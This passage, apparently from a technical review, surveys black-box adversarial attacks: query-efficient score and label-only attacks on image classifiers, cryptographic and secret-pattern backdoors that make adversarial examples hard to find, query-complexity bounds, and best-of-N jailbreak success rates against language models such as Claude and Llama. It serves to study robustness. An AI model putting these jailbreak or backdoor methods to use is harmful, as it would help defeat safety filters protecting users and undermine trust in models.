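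The choice of proposals made a large difference. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that the attack on ResNet-50 took 73 queries on average with solid squares, compared with 401 when it changed the same number of pixels in scattered positions with independent signs. They attribute the difference to the networks' small square filters, because a square patch fully covers more filter positions than any other shape of the same area. On VGG-16, the median number of queries was one, so the initial stripes alone fooled the model on at least half of the images, whereas unstructured noise usually succeeds on only a tiny fraction.

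This kind of search needs a path on which each change is an improvement by itself, and it is easy to build a model without one. Suppose a classifier is 90% confident that an image shows a panda. Brightening a patch in the top left corner raises the confidence to 95%, and so does brightening a patch in the bottom right corner, but brightening both lowers it to 40%. An attacker who keeps only improvements will reject each patch in turn and never try them together. Measuring slopes doesn't help either, because following them means darkening both patches. With ten patches that work only in combination, the attacker would have to guess all ten at once. For smooth scores, Andriushchenko and colleagues prove only that a variant of their attack reaches a point where the score is nearly flat, and the search may get stuck there, as it does in this example.

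Real networks can also defeat one search and not another. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked a classifier for handwritten digits whose designers had trained it to resist changes of limited size to each pixel. They limited the straight-line length of the change instead, to 2.5, and gave each gradient-free attack 10,000 queries. The share of digits that the model still got right was:

| Attack | Accuracy under attack |
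|---|---|
| SignHunter | 94.9% |
| SimBA | 75.8% |
| Bandits | 32.4% |
| Square Attack | 2.4% |

At least 92% of the digits had adversarial examples that SignHunter missed. SignHunter changes every pixel by the same amount, which is inefficient when the limit is on the perturbation's total length. A white-box attack with 100 random restarts left accuracy at 36%, also a worse result than Square Attack's, because the model masks its gradients.

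### Following the boundary with labels only

If the model returns only a label, most small changes to an image have no visible effect on the output. Label-only attacks get around this by starting from an image that the model already labels differently from the original. For example, if the original is a panda and any wrong label will do, the attacker can start from a photograph of a gibbon. The attacker then uses queries to bring that image closer to the panda, without letting the label change to "panda", until it is similar enough to count as an adversarial example.

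In the earliest well-known version, Boundary Attack, the attacker tries random steps towards the original photograph and keeps those that leave the label wrong. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, noted that this discards information, since a rejected step also shows where the boundary between the labels lies. Their attack repeats three operations.

1. Binary search. The attacker queries the midpoint between the misclassified image and the original. If the label is wrong, the midpoint becomes the new misclassified image. If it is right, the boundary lies in the other half. Each query halves the remaining interval. The stopping rule that *PopSkipJump* (2021) gives for the attack is a precision of d^(−3/2) times the distance to the original. For d = 3,072, that takes about 18 queries.
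2. Estimating the direction. From the boundary point x, the attacker sends B slightly different images x + δu, where each u is a random direction of length 1. Let φ be +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is right. The estimate is the average of φ(x + δu)·u. At the boundary, roughly half the images fall on each side, so the average points towards the wrong label. Further away, all the labels would be the same and the average would be noise.
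3. Moving. The attacker steps in the estimated direction, deeper into the region with the wrong label, and then returns to the binary search, which now usually ends closer to the original.

Labels are surprisingly informative at the boundary. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, study a related attack in which each answer reveals only whether a random direction brings the boundary closer. They show that q such answers, for directions at right angles, capture an expected share

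(1/d) · (2(q − 1)/π + 1)

of the squared length of the gradient. With exact scores the share would be q/d. For 200 directions and d = 3,072, the two figures are 4.2% and 6.5%, so replacing numbers with yes-or-no answers costs only about a third of the information.

The formula implies that 48 yes-or-no answers typically give a direction whose alignment with the gradient is about 0.1, where 1 is perfect. If the gradient is spread over many pixels, a blind guess, made by choosing plus and minus signs at random, is that well aligned only about once in 67 million tries. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes that the number of queries needed for purely random guessing grows exponentially with d.

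However, the attacker needs a boundary that the search can follow to a useful adversarial example. Chen and colleagues assume that the score behind the labels is smooth and has a nonzero slope at the boundary. Even with these assumptions and the exact gradient, they prove only that the search approaches a stationary point, where the line to the original image meets the boundary at a right angle. No small move along the boundary from there brings the image closer to the original.

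A model can have many stationary points that are too far from the original image to count as adversarial examples. Suppose a classifier labels every image within distance 10 of a photograph "panda" and everything beyond that "gibbon". The one exception is a ball of radius 1, centred at distance 2 from the photograph, which is also labelled "gibbon". The nearest adversarial example is then at distance 1. An attacker who starts from a real gibbon finds the outer boundary at distance 10. Every point on that boundary is equally far from the photograph, so moving along it brings the attacker no closer. The binary search could find the ball only if the line from the starting image to the photograph passed through it, and in 3,072 dimensions fewer than one in 10^900 directions do.

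Language models pose a more basic problem for this family of attacks. Researchers usually set no perturbation limit for a jailbreak, so a prompt on the wrong side of the boundary already succeeds, and an attacker who has the prompt needed to start the boundary search has no reason to run it.

### How the cost depends on the number of input values

The linear example needed about d queries, and in the general theory of gradient-free optimisation the number of queries depends on d in a similar way. Xu and colleagues analyse an idealised version of their attack, assuming that the distance to the boundary is a smooth, convex function of the search direction. "Convex" means roughly bowl-shaped, so the search can't get stuck before it reaches the shortest distance. They prove that the gap between the distance found and the shortest possible one shrinks at least as fast as 1/T² after T steps. Their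 bound implies that, for an attacker who tries q directions per step, the total number of queries grows in proportion to d for a given accuracy and smoothness. Using many steps with few queries each or a few steps with many makes little difference to this total.

Nesterov and Spokoiny (2017), whose analysis Xu and colleagues build on, likewise found that random gradient-free search usually needs at most about d times as many steps as methods with exact gradients. The guarantee for the variant of Square Attack also worsens with d. If the squares cover a fixed share of the image, the number of queries the guarantee requires grows in proportion to d.

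These results describe how many queries are enough in the worst case, and attacks on real classifiers usually take far fewer. The photographs Ilyas and colleagues attacked had about 268,000 values, and their median attack took 11,550 queries, about 4% of d. Square Attack's median on ResNet-50 was 11 queries, for photographs with 150,000 values. The worst case allows for any gradient, but the gradients of image classifiers have structure that an attacker can guess in advance.

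Xu and colleagues tested one such guess by drawing the random directions in one version of their label-only attack from a space with 9,408 dimensions instead of the full 268,000. After 10,000 queries against the network Inception-v4, the average distance between the adversarial example and the original was 3.9, compared with 9.3 without the restriction. Such a guess can be wrong for a particular image. Guo and colleagues' smooth wave patterns failed on images where changing single pixels succeeded.

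### Query counts from 2018 to 2020

The number of queries that attacks needed fell quickly in the early results on ImageNet photographs. The figure for Boundary Attack is an average from Guo and colleagues' comparison, because they give no median for it.

| Attack | Attacker sees | Goal | Success rate | Queries per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES (Ilyas and colleagues) | Scores | Chosen wrong label | 99.2% | Median 11,550 |
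| SimBA, single pixel values (Guo and colleagues) | Scores | Any wrong label | 98.6% | Median 944 |
| SimBA, wave patterns (Guo and colleagues) | Scores | Any wrong label | 97.8% | Median 582 |
| Square Attack on ResNet-50 (Andriushchenko and colleagues) | Scores | Any wrong label | 100% | Median 11 |
| Boundary Attack | Labels | Any wrong label | 100% | Average 123,407 |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because forcing a chosen label is harder than causing any error and the perturbation limits differ. Square Attack could change every pixel value by 0.05, which adds up to a straight-line distance of about 19 on a photograph at ResNet-50's input size. SimBA's changes averaged a distance of 3 to 4. When Andriushchenko and colleagues limited both attacks to a distance of 5, the median on ResNet-50 was 170 queries for Square Attack and 467 for the wave version of SimBA. SimBA also failed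 on 12.7% of the images, compared with 0.7% for Square Attack.

The number of queries needed also depends on the network and the images. SimBA needed more than 10,000 queries for some images on the Inception v3 network, while nearly all its attacks on DenseNet-121 succeeded within 6,000. On the small images of CIFAR-10, it succeeded every time with a median of 297 queries, even when the attack had to produce a specific wrong label.

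### Label-only attacks now

Newer label-only attacks need far fewer queries. In Liu and colleagues' attack, published in January 2026, the attacker first builds a blocky pattern of plus and minus changes from the photograph's mix of coarse and fine detail, without sending a query. The attacker then flips the signs of groups of blocks and keeps a flip if it brings the decision boundary closer. Much of the reduction in queries comes from the starting pattern. On ResNet-50, the median change per pixel needed to reach the boundary was 0.069 along such a pattern, compared with 0.341 along ordinary random noise. The perturbation limit was 0.05, so in many attacks the search had to reduce the change only slightly.

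Against ResNet-50, this attack succeeded on 55% of 200 photographs within 50 queries, 92% within 500 and all of them within 3,000. In the same comparison, HopSkipJump succeeded on 23% within 3,000 queries. Liu and colleagues also attacked commercial image-labelling services under the same limit. On Google Cloud Vision, one version of the attack succeeded on every test image with a median of 21 queries, and on Tencent's service it succeeded on 75%.

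Some standard models take more queries to fool. Liu and colleagues attacked a CLIP model, which labels an image by matching it against text descriptions, on photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings. The attack succeeded on 39.5% of the images within 50 queries, 78.5% within 1,000 and 100% within 40,000. Every image they tested therefore had an adversarial example within the limit, but the attack failed to find one for more than a fifth of them within 1,000 queries.

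Xu and colleagues' December 2025 attack was less effective against another CLIP model, succeeding on 30.7% of images within 10,000 queries. The attack was under a limit on straight-line distance equivalent to a typical change of about 8/255 per pixel value. When gradients from two substitute models guided the search, the success rate rose to 78.8%.

### Models trained on adversarial examples

Adversarial training is the main defence that remained effective after the attacks of 2018. The developer generates adversarial examples throughout training and teaches the model to label them correctly. Athalye and colleagues found no sign that this obfuscates gradients. Uesato and colleagues checked by attacking an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model with perturbations limited to 8/255. Its accuracy was 47% under a gradient-based attack and 51% under SPSA, which is gradient-free. For only 0.2% of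 images, SPSA succeeded where the gradient-based attack failed. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports a similar pattern for a stronger model, whose accuracy was 61.1% under the gradient-based attack and 64.9% under SPSA.

If gradient masking explained these models' resistance, the gradient-free attack should have found many adversarial examples that the gradient-based attack missed. More likely, many of the images have no adversarial example within the limit. One example is the handwritten-digit model that Square Attack broke so thoroughly using a kind of change the model wasn't trained to resist. Under the limit it was trained for, up to 0.3 per pixel, its accuracy was still 88.25% after 50 runs of Square Attack with 20,000 queries each. The best white-box attack at the time lowered it only slightly further, to 88.13%.

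Recent label-only attacks haven't overcome adversarial training within small budgets. With 1,000 queries per image, the better of the two versions of Liu and colleagues' attack succeeded on 22.5% of images against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model and 50.5% against an ImageNet model. HopSkipJump succeeded on 4.5% and 10.5%. These figures alone don't show why the attacks failed on the other images. Some may have no adversarial example within the perturbation limit, in which case no query budget would be enough. Others may be like the CLIP images on which attacks failed with 1,000 queries but succeeded before 40,000.

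## Models whose adversarial examples are provably costly to find

Sometimes we can know why an attack failed. Researchers can design a model in which every image has an adversarial example nearby, and prove that finding it takes more queries than any attacker could send.

### A secret pattern in the lowest bits

Suppose a classifier for small colour images never gives a wrong label when each value in an image changes by up to 8/255. Its developer then picks 64 of the 3,072 values that make up each image and randomly assigns "odd" or "even" to each of the 64. The developer adds a rule that makes the classifier give a wrong label if all 64 values in an image match this pattern. For all other images, the classifier's output stays the same.

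Every image now has an adversarial example very close to it, because turning an odd value into an even one takes a single step of 1/255 and the attacker has to change at most 64 values. But an attacker who doesn't know the pattern can only guess among 2^64 patterns (about 1.8 × 10^19), and each query tests one of them. As in the proof with the hidden variant, Q queries therefore succeed with probability at most Q/2^64, which is about one in 18 trillion for a million queries.

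The searches that work well on ordinary networks don't help here, whether the attacker sees exact confidences or only labels. An attacker who measures changes in confidence is measuring the original robust classifier, which has no adversarial examples to find. Following the boundary between two labels keeps the attacker on that classifier's boundary, which is outside the perturbation limit.

This holds only if the answers reveal nothing about a partly correct guess. If the confidence in the right label fell slightly for each of the 64 values that matched, an attacker could change the values one at a time and learn the whole pattern in 65 queries. That classifier would have the same adversarial examples as the original, at the same distances and with the same hit rate for random guesses, but the original takes about 10^19 queries to break.

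The secret pattern has two weaknesses. Someone who can read the network's weights can probably read the pattern too. Because the same pattern works on every image, an attacker who obtains a few images that trigger the rule can work out what they have in common.

### Replacing the pattern with a digital signature

Cryptography can remove both weaknesses. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) addresses the threat of dishonest trainers, such as a company that trains a loan-approval model for a bank and keeps a secret way, called a backdoor, to get any application approved. Anyone with the backdoor's secret key can change the model's output by changing the input slightly.

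Their simplest backdoor is much like the secret pattern. It divides the input values into n groups and checks whether the number of non-negative values in each group is odd or even. If all n results match a secret string of n bits, the backdoor activates. Any given input matches a randomly chosen string with probability 2^-n, while someone who knows the string can make any input match by flipping the signs of at most n values. They suggest an n of around 2,048, which rules out guessing, but anyone who inspects the network can still see the string.

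The main version by Goldwasser and colleagues uses a digital signature scheme. The owner of a private key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Without the private key, producing a valid signature is computationally infeasible, even after seeing valid signatures on many other messages. The model contains only the public key, and it treats one part of the input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives whatever output the key holder chose. Otherwise, it behaves as before.

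Goldwasser and colleagues prove that without the private key, no efficient algorithm can find a single input on which the original and backdoored models differ, even if it can read every weight. ("Efficient" means that the running time grows only polynomially with the length of the keys.) Seeing some inputs that open the backdoor doesn't help an attacker find others, because each signature is valid only for its own message. Like much of modern cryptography, the proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert.

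If the original model was perfectly robust, every input to the backdoored model has an adversarial example nearby, but no efficient attacker can find any of them. Perfectly robust models exist for simple tasks. In the task with two spheres of radius 1 and 1.3, a classifier that divides the classes at a distance of 1.15 from the centre still labels every input correctly after any change shorter than 0.15. The adversarially trained photograph classifiers described above are far from perfectly robust.

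The backdoor doesn't protect a model that isn't robust, because the number of queries an attacker needs depends on the adversarial examples that are easiest to find. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a backdoored model may have other adversarial examples, so they prove only that the backdoored inputs don't make it easier to find new adversarial examples. If a developer added a signature check to a standard ResNet-50, the attacks from the previous section would work as well as before, since they would find the ordinary adversarial examples rather than the backdoored ones.

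A backdoor can also be hard to detect even when adversarial examples are easy to find without its key. For one type of network, Goldwasser and colleagues hide a backdoor that no efficient algorithm can detect from the weights, assuming that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. But *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that in this construction an attacker without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples stronger than those the key provides.

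### Different inputs with nearly equal outputs

Bogdanov and colleagues prove their own hardness result for deep networks, including honestly trained ones, that meet three constraints.

1. The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix of random numbers drawn from the bell curve, which reduces n input values to a smaller number m. Training leaves this matrix unchanged.
2. The remaining layers roughly preserve distances. Points that are close together when they enter these layers stay fairly close, and points that are far apart stay fairly far apart.
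3. The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

A counting argument shows that such networks contain pairs of different inputs with almost identical outputs. There are 2^n ways to change each of the n input values by either +1 or −1. A typical change of this kind moves each of the first layer's m outputs by around √n. A random one moves all m outputs by less than κ√n, for some small κ, with probability about (0.8κ)^m. The expected number of changes that do so is therefore about 2^n · (0.8κ)^m, which is at least one as long as κ is above roughly 1.25 × 2^(−n/m). With 1,000 input values and 50 first-layer outputs, some change to all 1,000 values should move every output by only about a millionth of the usual amount.

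That change seems hard to find. The best efficient algorithm that Bogdanov and colleagues cite gets κ down to about √(m/n), or 0.22 in this example, ignoring a constant factor. They prove that if lattice problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient algorithm can get κ anywhere near a millionth, even with access to all the weights. New encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers rely on the same belief. The second constraint extends the result to the whole network. Since the later layers can't bring distant points together, two inputs with nearly equal final outputs must already have nearly equal outputs after the first layer.

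A dishonest trainer can avoid the difficulty by choosing the secret change first and then drawing a random matrix to fit it. In a small test with 100 inputs and 10 outputs, Bogdanov and colleagues planted a change that moved the outputs by a total distance of 1.6 × 10^-10. The best of three search algorithms found one that moved them by 0.03. The planted change was much stronger than any such a matrix would normally contain, so the test shows how badly the searches did but not how close the natural pairs are.

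Bogdanov and colleagues call these pairs invariance-based adversarial examples, because the output stays almost the same when it should change. A face-recognition system that compares the outputs for two photographs could mistake one person for another in this way. The panda that GoogLeNet labelled "gibbon" is the opposite case, where a small change to the input has a large effect on the output. Their theorem therefore doesn't show that small harmful changes are hard to find.

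Ordinary classifiers also tend to violate the second constraint, because their last layer reduces each input to a few class scores, so very different inputs must produce the same output. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore trained a network that turns small pictures of clothing into lists of numbers, rather than a classifier. A simple classifier applied to those numbers was right about 89% of the time, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. Networks that meet the constraints can therefore learn something useful, at least on an easy task.

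### Counting queries when computing power is unlimited

The results from cryptography assume that the attacker has limited computing power. An attacker with unlimited computing power who knew the public key could work out a valid signature without sending any queries. Głuch and Urbanke instead limit only the number of queries.

Their attacker, as before, knows the task and the learning algorithm but not the training examples, which would give the model away. The classifier has two labels, so each of the attacker's q queries gets a yes-or-no answer. The attacker must then commit to a perturbation rule, which assigns to every possible input a changed version within the perturbation limit. The rule defeats the model if it causes at least half the errors that full knowledge would allow. The attacker may fail with probability κ, which is 0.01 in the main definition. (This κ has nothing to do with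 the one for the random matrix.)

Let s be the largest share of the possible trained models that any single rule defeats, counting each model in proportion to how likely training is to produce it. Głuch and Urbanke prove that the attacker needs at least

log₂((1 − κ)/s)

queries. Their proof uses entropy, but a simple count gives the same result. Draw the attacker's plan as a tree. The first query is at the root, and one branch leads from it for "yes" and another for "no". Each branch leads to the next query, which may depend on the answers so far. After q queries the tree has at most 2^q endpoints, and at each endpoint the attacker commits to one rule. However clever the plan, it contains at most 2^q different rules. Each rule defeats at most a share s of the possible models, so the whole plan defeats at most 2^q · s of them. To succeed with probability 1 − κ, the attacker therefore needs

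2^q · s ≥ 1 − κ,

and taking logarithms gives the bound. (If an answer could take more than two values, the tree would have more branches and the bound would be lower.)

The logarithm makes the bound hard to use in practice. Suppose an attacker prepares a rule on a similar model, without querying the target, and the rule would defeat one in a thousand of the models training could have produced. Then s is at least 0.001, and the bound can't guarantee that an attack needs more than 10 queries. For the bound to guarantee more than 10,000, s would have to be below about 10^-3010.

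A model can also be much harder to attack than the bound implies. For the classifier with the secret pattern, the best rule writes one guess into half of all images and a second guess into the other half. This defeats two of the 2^64 possible models, so s is 2^-63 and the bound is 63 queries, but the attacker needs about 1.8 × 10^19. The bound is so much lower because it allows for answers that split the remaining possibilities in half, whereas an answer from this classifier almost always rules out just one pattern.

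### Nearest neighbours and straight lines

The bound is more informative for the nearest-neighbour method, where it explains why the number of queries grows in proportion to m, the number of training examples. Let z be the distance between the two parallel line segments, and suppose the attacker can move a point by up to z/10. The boundary is within reach of a segment only where neighbouring training examples on that segment are at least about 1.79z apart. If z is twice the average spacing, at most about one gap in 36 is that long. Because the gaps are independent, a single rule would have to work for many of them at once, and the share of models it defeats shrinks exponentially as m grows. The bound depends on the logarithm of that share, so the number of queries is proportional to m.

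This result applies only to an attacker who has to come close to the best possible attack. An attacker who sends no queries can push every point straight towards the other segment, which causes a fixed share of the possible errors however large m is. The attacker needs queries to cause the remaining errors, such as those at points near the edge of a gap that have to move diagonally. So the result doesn't mean that a large training set protects most of the vulnerable points.

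A learning algorithm that separates the same two classes with a straight line is far easier to attack. The attacker can find where the line passes between the segments at the left end by querying the midpoint and repeatedly halving the interval, then do the same at the right end. Ten halvings locate each crossing to within a thousandth of the starting interval, so about 20 queries reveal almost the whole boundary. Głuch and Urbanke conclude that the number of queries is constant, regardless of how many examples the line was fitted to.

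If the algorithm always chooses the line with the widest margin, as a support vector machine does, the line ends up midway between the segments given enough data. No point then has an adversarial example within z/10, and the query complexity is zero by definition, because the attacker can match the best possible attack by doing nothing. A low query complexity therefore does not always mean that a model is vulnerable.

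### What accuracy and added randomness can guarantee

Głuch and Urbanke also return to the two spheres, with a network whose one hidden layer squares its values. The boundary it learns is an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere. Describing an ellipsoid in d dimensions takes roughly d²/2 numbers, or about 125,000 for 500 dimensions, so they expect that an attacker could succeed with on the order of d² queries.

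Głuch and Urbanke prove a lower bound of order d, but only for a simplified model in which all the errors form a single cap around a random direction on one of the spheres. In high dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any guess, so the share of possible caps that one rule can exploit falls exponentially with d. As with the nearest-neighbour method, the bound applies to an attacker who has to come close to the best possible attack. They conjecture that the real network, with its more complicated errors, is at least as hard to attack. Even if they are right, a bound of order d in 500 dimensions suggests protection against hundreds of queries, not millions.

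Another of their theorems links query complexity to accuracy. Suppose the trained model has an error rate of at most δ, and any given input within the attacker's reach has a probability of at most Cδ of being an error, over the choice of training examples. A fixed rule then turns at most a share Cδ of inputs into errors on average. If full knowledge of the model would allow errors on a share η of inputs, the rule has to reach η/2 to succeed. It can do so for at most about 2Cδ/η of the possible models, since otherwise its average would be too high. Putting this share into the bound, with some allowance for unusual training sets, gives at least

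log₂(η/(3Cδ))

queries. Halving the error rate adds just one query. For Gilmer and colleagues' network with an error rate of about 10^-20, half of all points have an adversarial example within a distance of 0.18. Even with C equal to 1, the most favourable realistic value, the theorem guarantees only 64 queries for it.

Developers can also add randomness on purpose. Głuch and Urbanke describe a defence, based on earlier work of theirs, that works with any accurate classifier. It smooths the classifier's output and divides up the input space at random, and the attacker doesn't know the random choices. The error rate at most doubles. If the two classes are at least a distance D apart and the perturbation limit is ε, the attacker needs a number of queries of at least the order of

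D/(ε√d).

For images whose values lie between 0 and 1, D can't be more than √d, the distance between opposite corners of the space. The guarantee is therefore at most about 1/ε, ignoring a constant factor. Changing every value of a small colour image by 8/255 moves it a straight-line distance of about 1.7, for which the guarantee is less than one query. A guarantee of 10,000 queries would require an ε of about 0.0001. Głuch and Urbanke write that an efficient defence with a guarantee exponential in d "would arguably solve the adversarial robustness problem", but they don't have one.

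### Attackers that never miss

*Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2020) sets a harder goal for the attacker. It defines a perfect attacker as one that finds an adversarial example for every given input that has one. The number of queries required can depend on something as minor as the shape of the perturbation limit.

Some classifiers divide a plane with a straight line. If the attacker may move a point anywhere within a diamond around it, five queries are enough to find an adversarial example whenever one exists, one at the point itself and one at each corner. This works because any line that cuts off part of the diamond also cuts off a corner. If the limit is a circle instead, no finite number of queries is always enough, because the line might cut off a thin sliver between the points the attacker has tried. A small tolerance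 solves this, since an attacker who makes 23 evenly spaced queries on a circle 1% larger will detect every line that enters the original circle.

For other simple classifiers, tolerance doesn't help. Ashtiani and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels one unknown point in the plane differently from all the others. Whatever points a tester has queried, the special point could be somewhere else, inside the circle or far outside it. This is the same problem as the secret pattern, but with infinitely many possibilities. They state these results for an outside tester measuring a model's robustness, but a perfect attacker could make the same measurement, so no perfect attacker with a fixed budget exists either.

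Their main theorem concerns perfect attackers that query only inputs within the perturbation limit and need at most a fixed number of queries per input. Suppose such an attacker exists for a family of models, the family contains a model that is perfectly robust on the task, and the family meets a technical condition. Then a developer can learn a robust model from about as many training examples as ordinary learning takes.

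In the proof, the developer adds to the training set the points that the attacker would query for each training example, with the labels that the robust model gives them. Because the attacker finds an adversarial example whenever one exists, any model in the family that agrees with the robust one on all these points has no adversarial examples around the training examples. The attacker uses a fixed number of queries per example, so the training set doesn't grow by much.

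The theorem also implies that if robust learning takes far more examples than ordinary learning, no attacker of this kind can exist. Ashtiani and colleagues conclude that in such cases, "even if adversarial points exist, finding them is going to be hard". That goes further than the theorem does. The theorem doesn't rule out an attacker who misses one image in a hundred, because that attacker isn't perfect. It also doesn't rule out the boundary-following attacks, which break the second condition by starting from an image far outside the perturbation limit.

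### Are these models too contrived to matter?

It is unclear how these constructions relate to real models, because nobody protects a photograph classifier by hiding a 64-bit trigger in it.

A single exception, even a contrived one, disproves a claim about every model. Some of the exceptions here are less artificial than the secret pattern. Random first layers are an established technique, and the hidden pairs in Bogdanov and colleagues' networks exist even if nobody planted them. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a network can check a signature in as few as four layers. They also describe earlier work by Garg, Jha, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody that uses signatures as a defence. Genuine inputs come with a signature that the classifier checks, and adversarial examples exist but no efficient attacker can find them. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues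 (2026) plant backdoors in standard image classifiers, but they prove only that detecting the backdoor is hard, not that finding an input that triggers it is hard.

These results give a provider little reason to think that an ordinary image classifier is safe. Liu and colleagues' label-only attack fooled ResNet-50 on every photograph they tried within 3,000 queries. Some of the hard-to-find adversarial examples are also easy to remove. If the developer randomised the lowest bit of every pixel value before classification, the secret pattern would stop working even for someone who knew it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a more general remedy, averaging the model's output over random noise added to the input. This removes backdoors that rely on changes much smaller than the noise, but a trainer who knows the noise level can plant one that needs a larger change, and more noise makes the model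 less accurate.

Results like Liu and colleagues' are evidence only about the networks tested, though. The known adversarial examples in trained networks are the ones somebody managed to find, often using the weights, so adversarial examples in general may be harder to find than these suggest. Being easy to find with the weights also doesn't make them easy to find with queries, as with the 64-bit classifier, where someone who can read the pattern in the weights needs no queries.

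Results from Uesato and colleagues give a rough measure of this gap for one model, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier. On about 4% of images, their gradient-based attack found an adversarial example and their gradient-free attack did not. The gap would probably have been wider if they had used a small query budget instead of a very large one.

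## How success grows with the number of queries

A model's vulnerability is a matter of degree that depends on how many queries the attacker can make. When Liu and colleagues attacked the CLIP model, for example, the share of images on which their attack succeeded was still rising after 1,000 queries. Researchers have studied how success grows with the number of queries most closely for language models, where the simplest attack is to repeat the same request until the model gives a forbidden answer.

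An attack that succeeds less often than another on the first try can overtake it as the number of tries grows. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. One had the lower success rate with a single try per request but the higher rate by the 15th try. After 1,000 tries it had succeeded on 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for the other. A test with one try per request would have ranked the two attacks wrongly for an attacker who could make 15 or more.

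### Averages that leave out the failures

Papers often summarise an attack by the typical number of queries it took when it succeeded, which is misleading because it leaves out the failures. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of two attacks on a Llama model behind a filter, with 100 tries at each of 100 harmful requests. The attack that needed a median of only 2.8 queries when it succeeded broke 6% of the requests, while the one that needed a median of 25.2 broke 23%.

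When an attack rarely succeeds within its budget, the average number of queries per successful attack mostly reflects the budget. Suppose each query has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding and the attacker stops after 100 queries. The attack succeeds 0.01% of the time. A success is about equally likely to come at any of the 100 queries, so the average successful attack takes about 50. With a budget of 10,000 queries, the same attack succeeds 1% of the time and the average rises to about 5,000.

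Taking the median over all requests, with each failure counted as "more than 100" queries, avoids the problem. For both attacks on the filtered model, that median is "more than 100", because each attack failed on more than half of the requests.

### Requests with different hit rates

The formula for random tries, 1 − (1 − p)^N, assumes that every request has the same hit rate p, but hit rates vary. Suppose half the requests have a hit rate of 2% and the other half can't be broken. The average hit rate is 1%, but after 500 tries at each request the attacker has broken about half of them and can't break the rest. If every request had a hit rate of 1%, the attacker would have broken over 99% of them. For a given average, variation between requests always lowers the success rate after more than one try, because repeated hits on an easy request gain the attacker nothing.

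Feng and colleagues describe the variation with a Beta distribution, in which the density of requests with hit rate p is proportional to

p^(a−1) · (1 − p)^(b−1).

B(a, b) is the area under this expression for p between 0 and 1. The average hit rate is a/(a + b). When a is below 1, many requests have hit rates close to zero.

A request with hit rate p survives N tries with probability (1 − p)^N. Multiplying the density by this factor just raises b by N, so the average chance of survival is B(a, b + N)/B(a, b). The expected success rate after N tries is therefore

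1 − B(a, b + N)/B(a, b).

With a = 0.5 and b = 50, the average hit rate is 0.99%. The table compares this case with one where every request has a hit rate of exactly 0.99%.

| Tries per request | Success with varying hit rates | Success with a single hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 42% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 78% | 99.995% |
| 10,000 | 93% | Effectively 100% |

To break 99% of the requests, the attacker needs 463 tries per request in the single-rate case and nearly 500,000 in the other. The two cases look the same in a test with one try per request.

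The single-rate column also applies to an attacker who wants a forbidden answer to any request, no matter which. If this attacker makes 100 tries, each at a new request drawn from the varied set, the chance of at least one success is 63%. Making all 100 tries at one randomly chosen request gives only a 42% chance. An attacker's total budget can also be larger than the budget per request. Someone who makes up to 100 tries at each of 100 requests may send 10,000 queries.

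Variation between requests makes early tries succeed more often than later ones, even if the model and the attack stay the same. In the Beta example, 42% of requests break within the first 100 tries, but only 23% of the rest break within the next 100, because most of the easy ones have already broken.

In a June 2026 study of Anthropic's models, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco tried 7,826 harmful requests with an iterative attack of at most three steps, each of which could involve several queries. The first step produced 247 of the 477 successes against Claude Fable 5 and 364 of the 670 against Claude Fable 5.1. If every step had the same chance of success on every request, the successes would have been spread almost evenly over the three steps, because only 6% to 9% of the requests succeeded. So the requests differed in difficulty, or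 the later steps worked less well, or both.

Franco concludes that extra steps help the attacker little. The data support this for the second and third steps, but we can't tell from them what a hundred steps would achieve. In the Beta example, too, each try adds less to the success rate than the one before, yet the rate more than doubles between 100 and 10,000 tries.

### Repeated tries on language models

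A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. An attacker may succeed just by asking again. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five open models without a jailbreak. For each request, they took one answer with the model always choosing the most likely next word, then 10,000 answers with the usual randomness. The table shows the share of requests that got at least one answer an automated judge rated harmful.

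| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Three of the models looked about equally safe on a single answer but differed widely in safety after 10,000. The models' ranking can also change. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B with few samples, but to more requests after 1,000 samples.

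Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, had earlier measured how success grew with the number of tries for an actual attack on the leading models of the time. They made up to 10,000 tries at each of 159 harmful requests. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the attack got harmful answers to 41% of the requests within 100 tries and 78% within 10,000, whereas asking once without the attack worked on 0.6%. On GPT-4o, a run with up to 100 tries per request cost $9 and succeeded on half of the requests. When they sent successful prompts again, only about 20% of the new answers were harmful, so many of the successes were partly due to luck.

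### Does success follow a power law?

Hughes and colleagues found that their curves roughly fitted a power law, with

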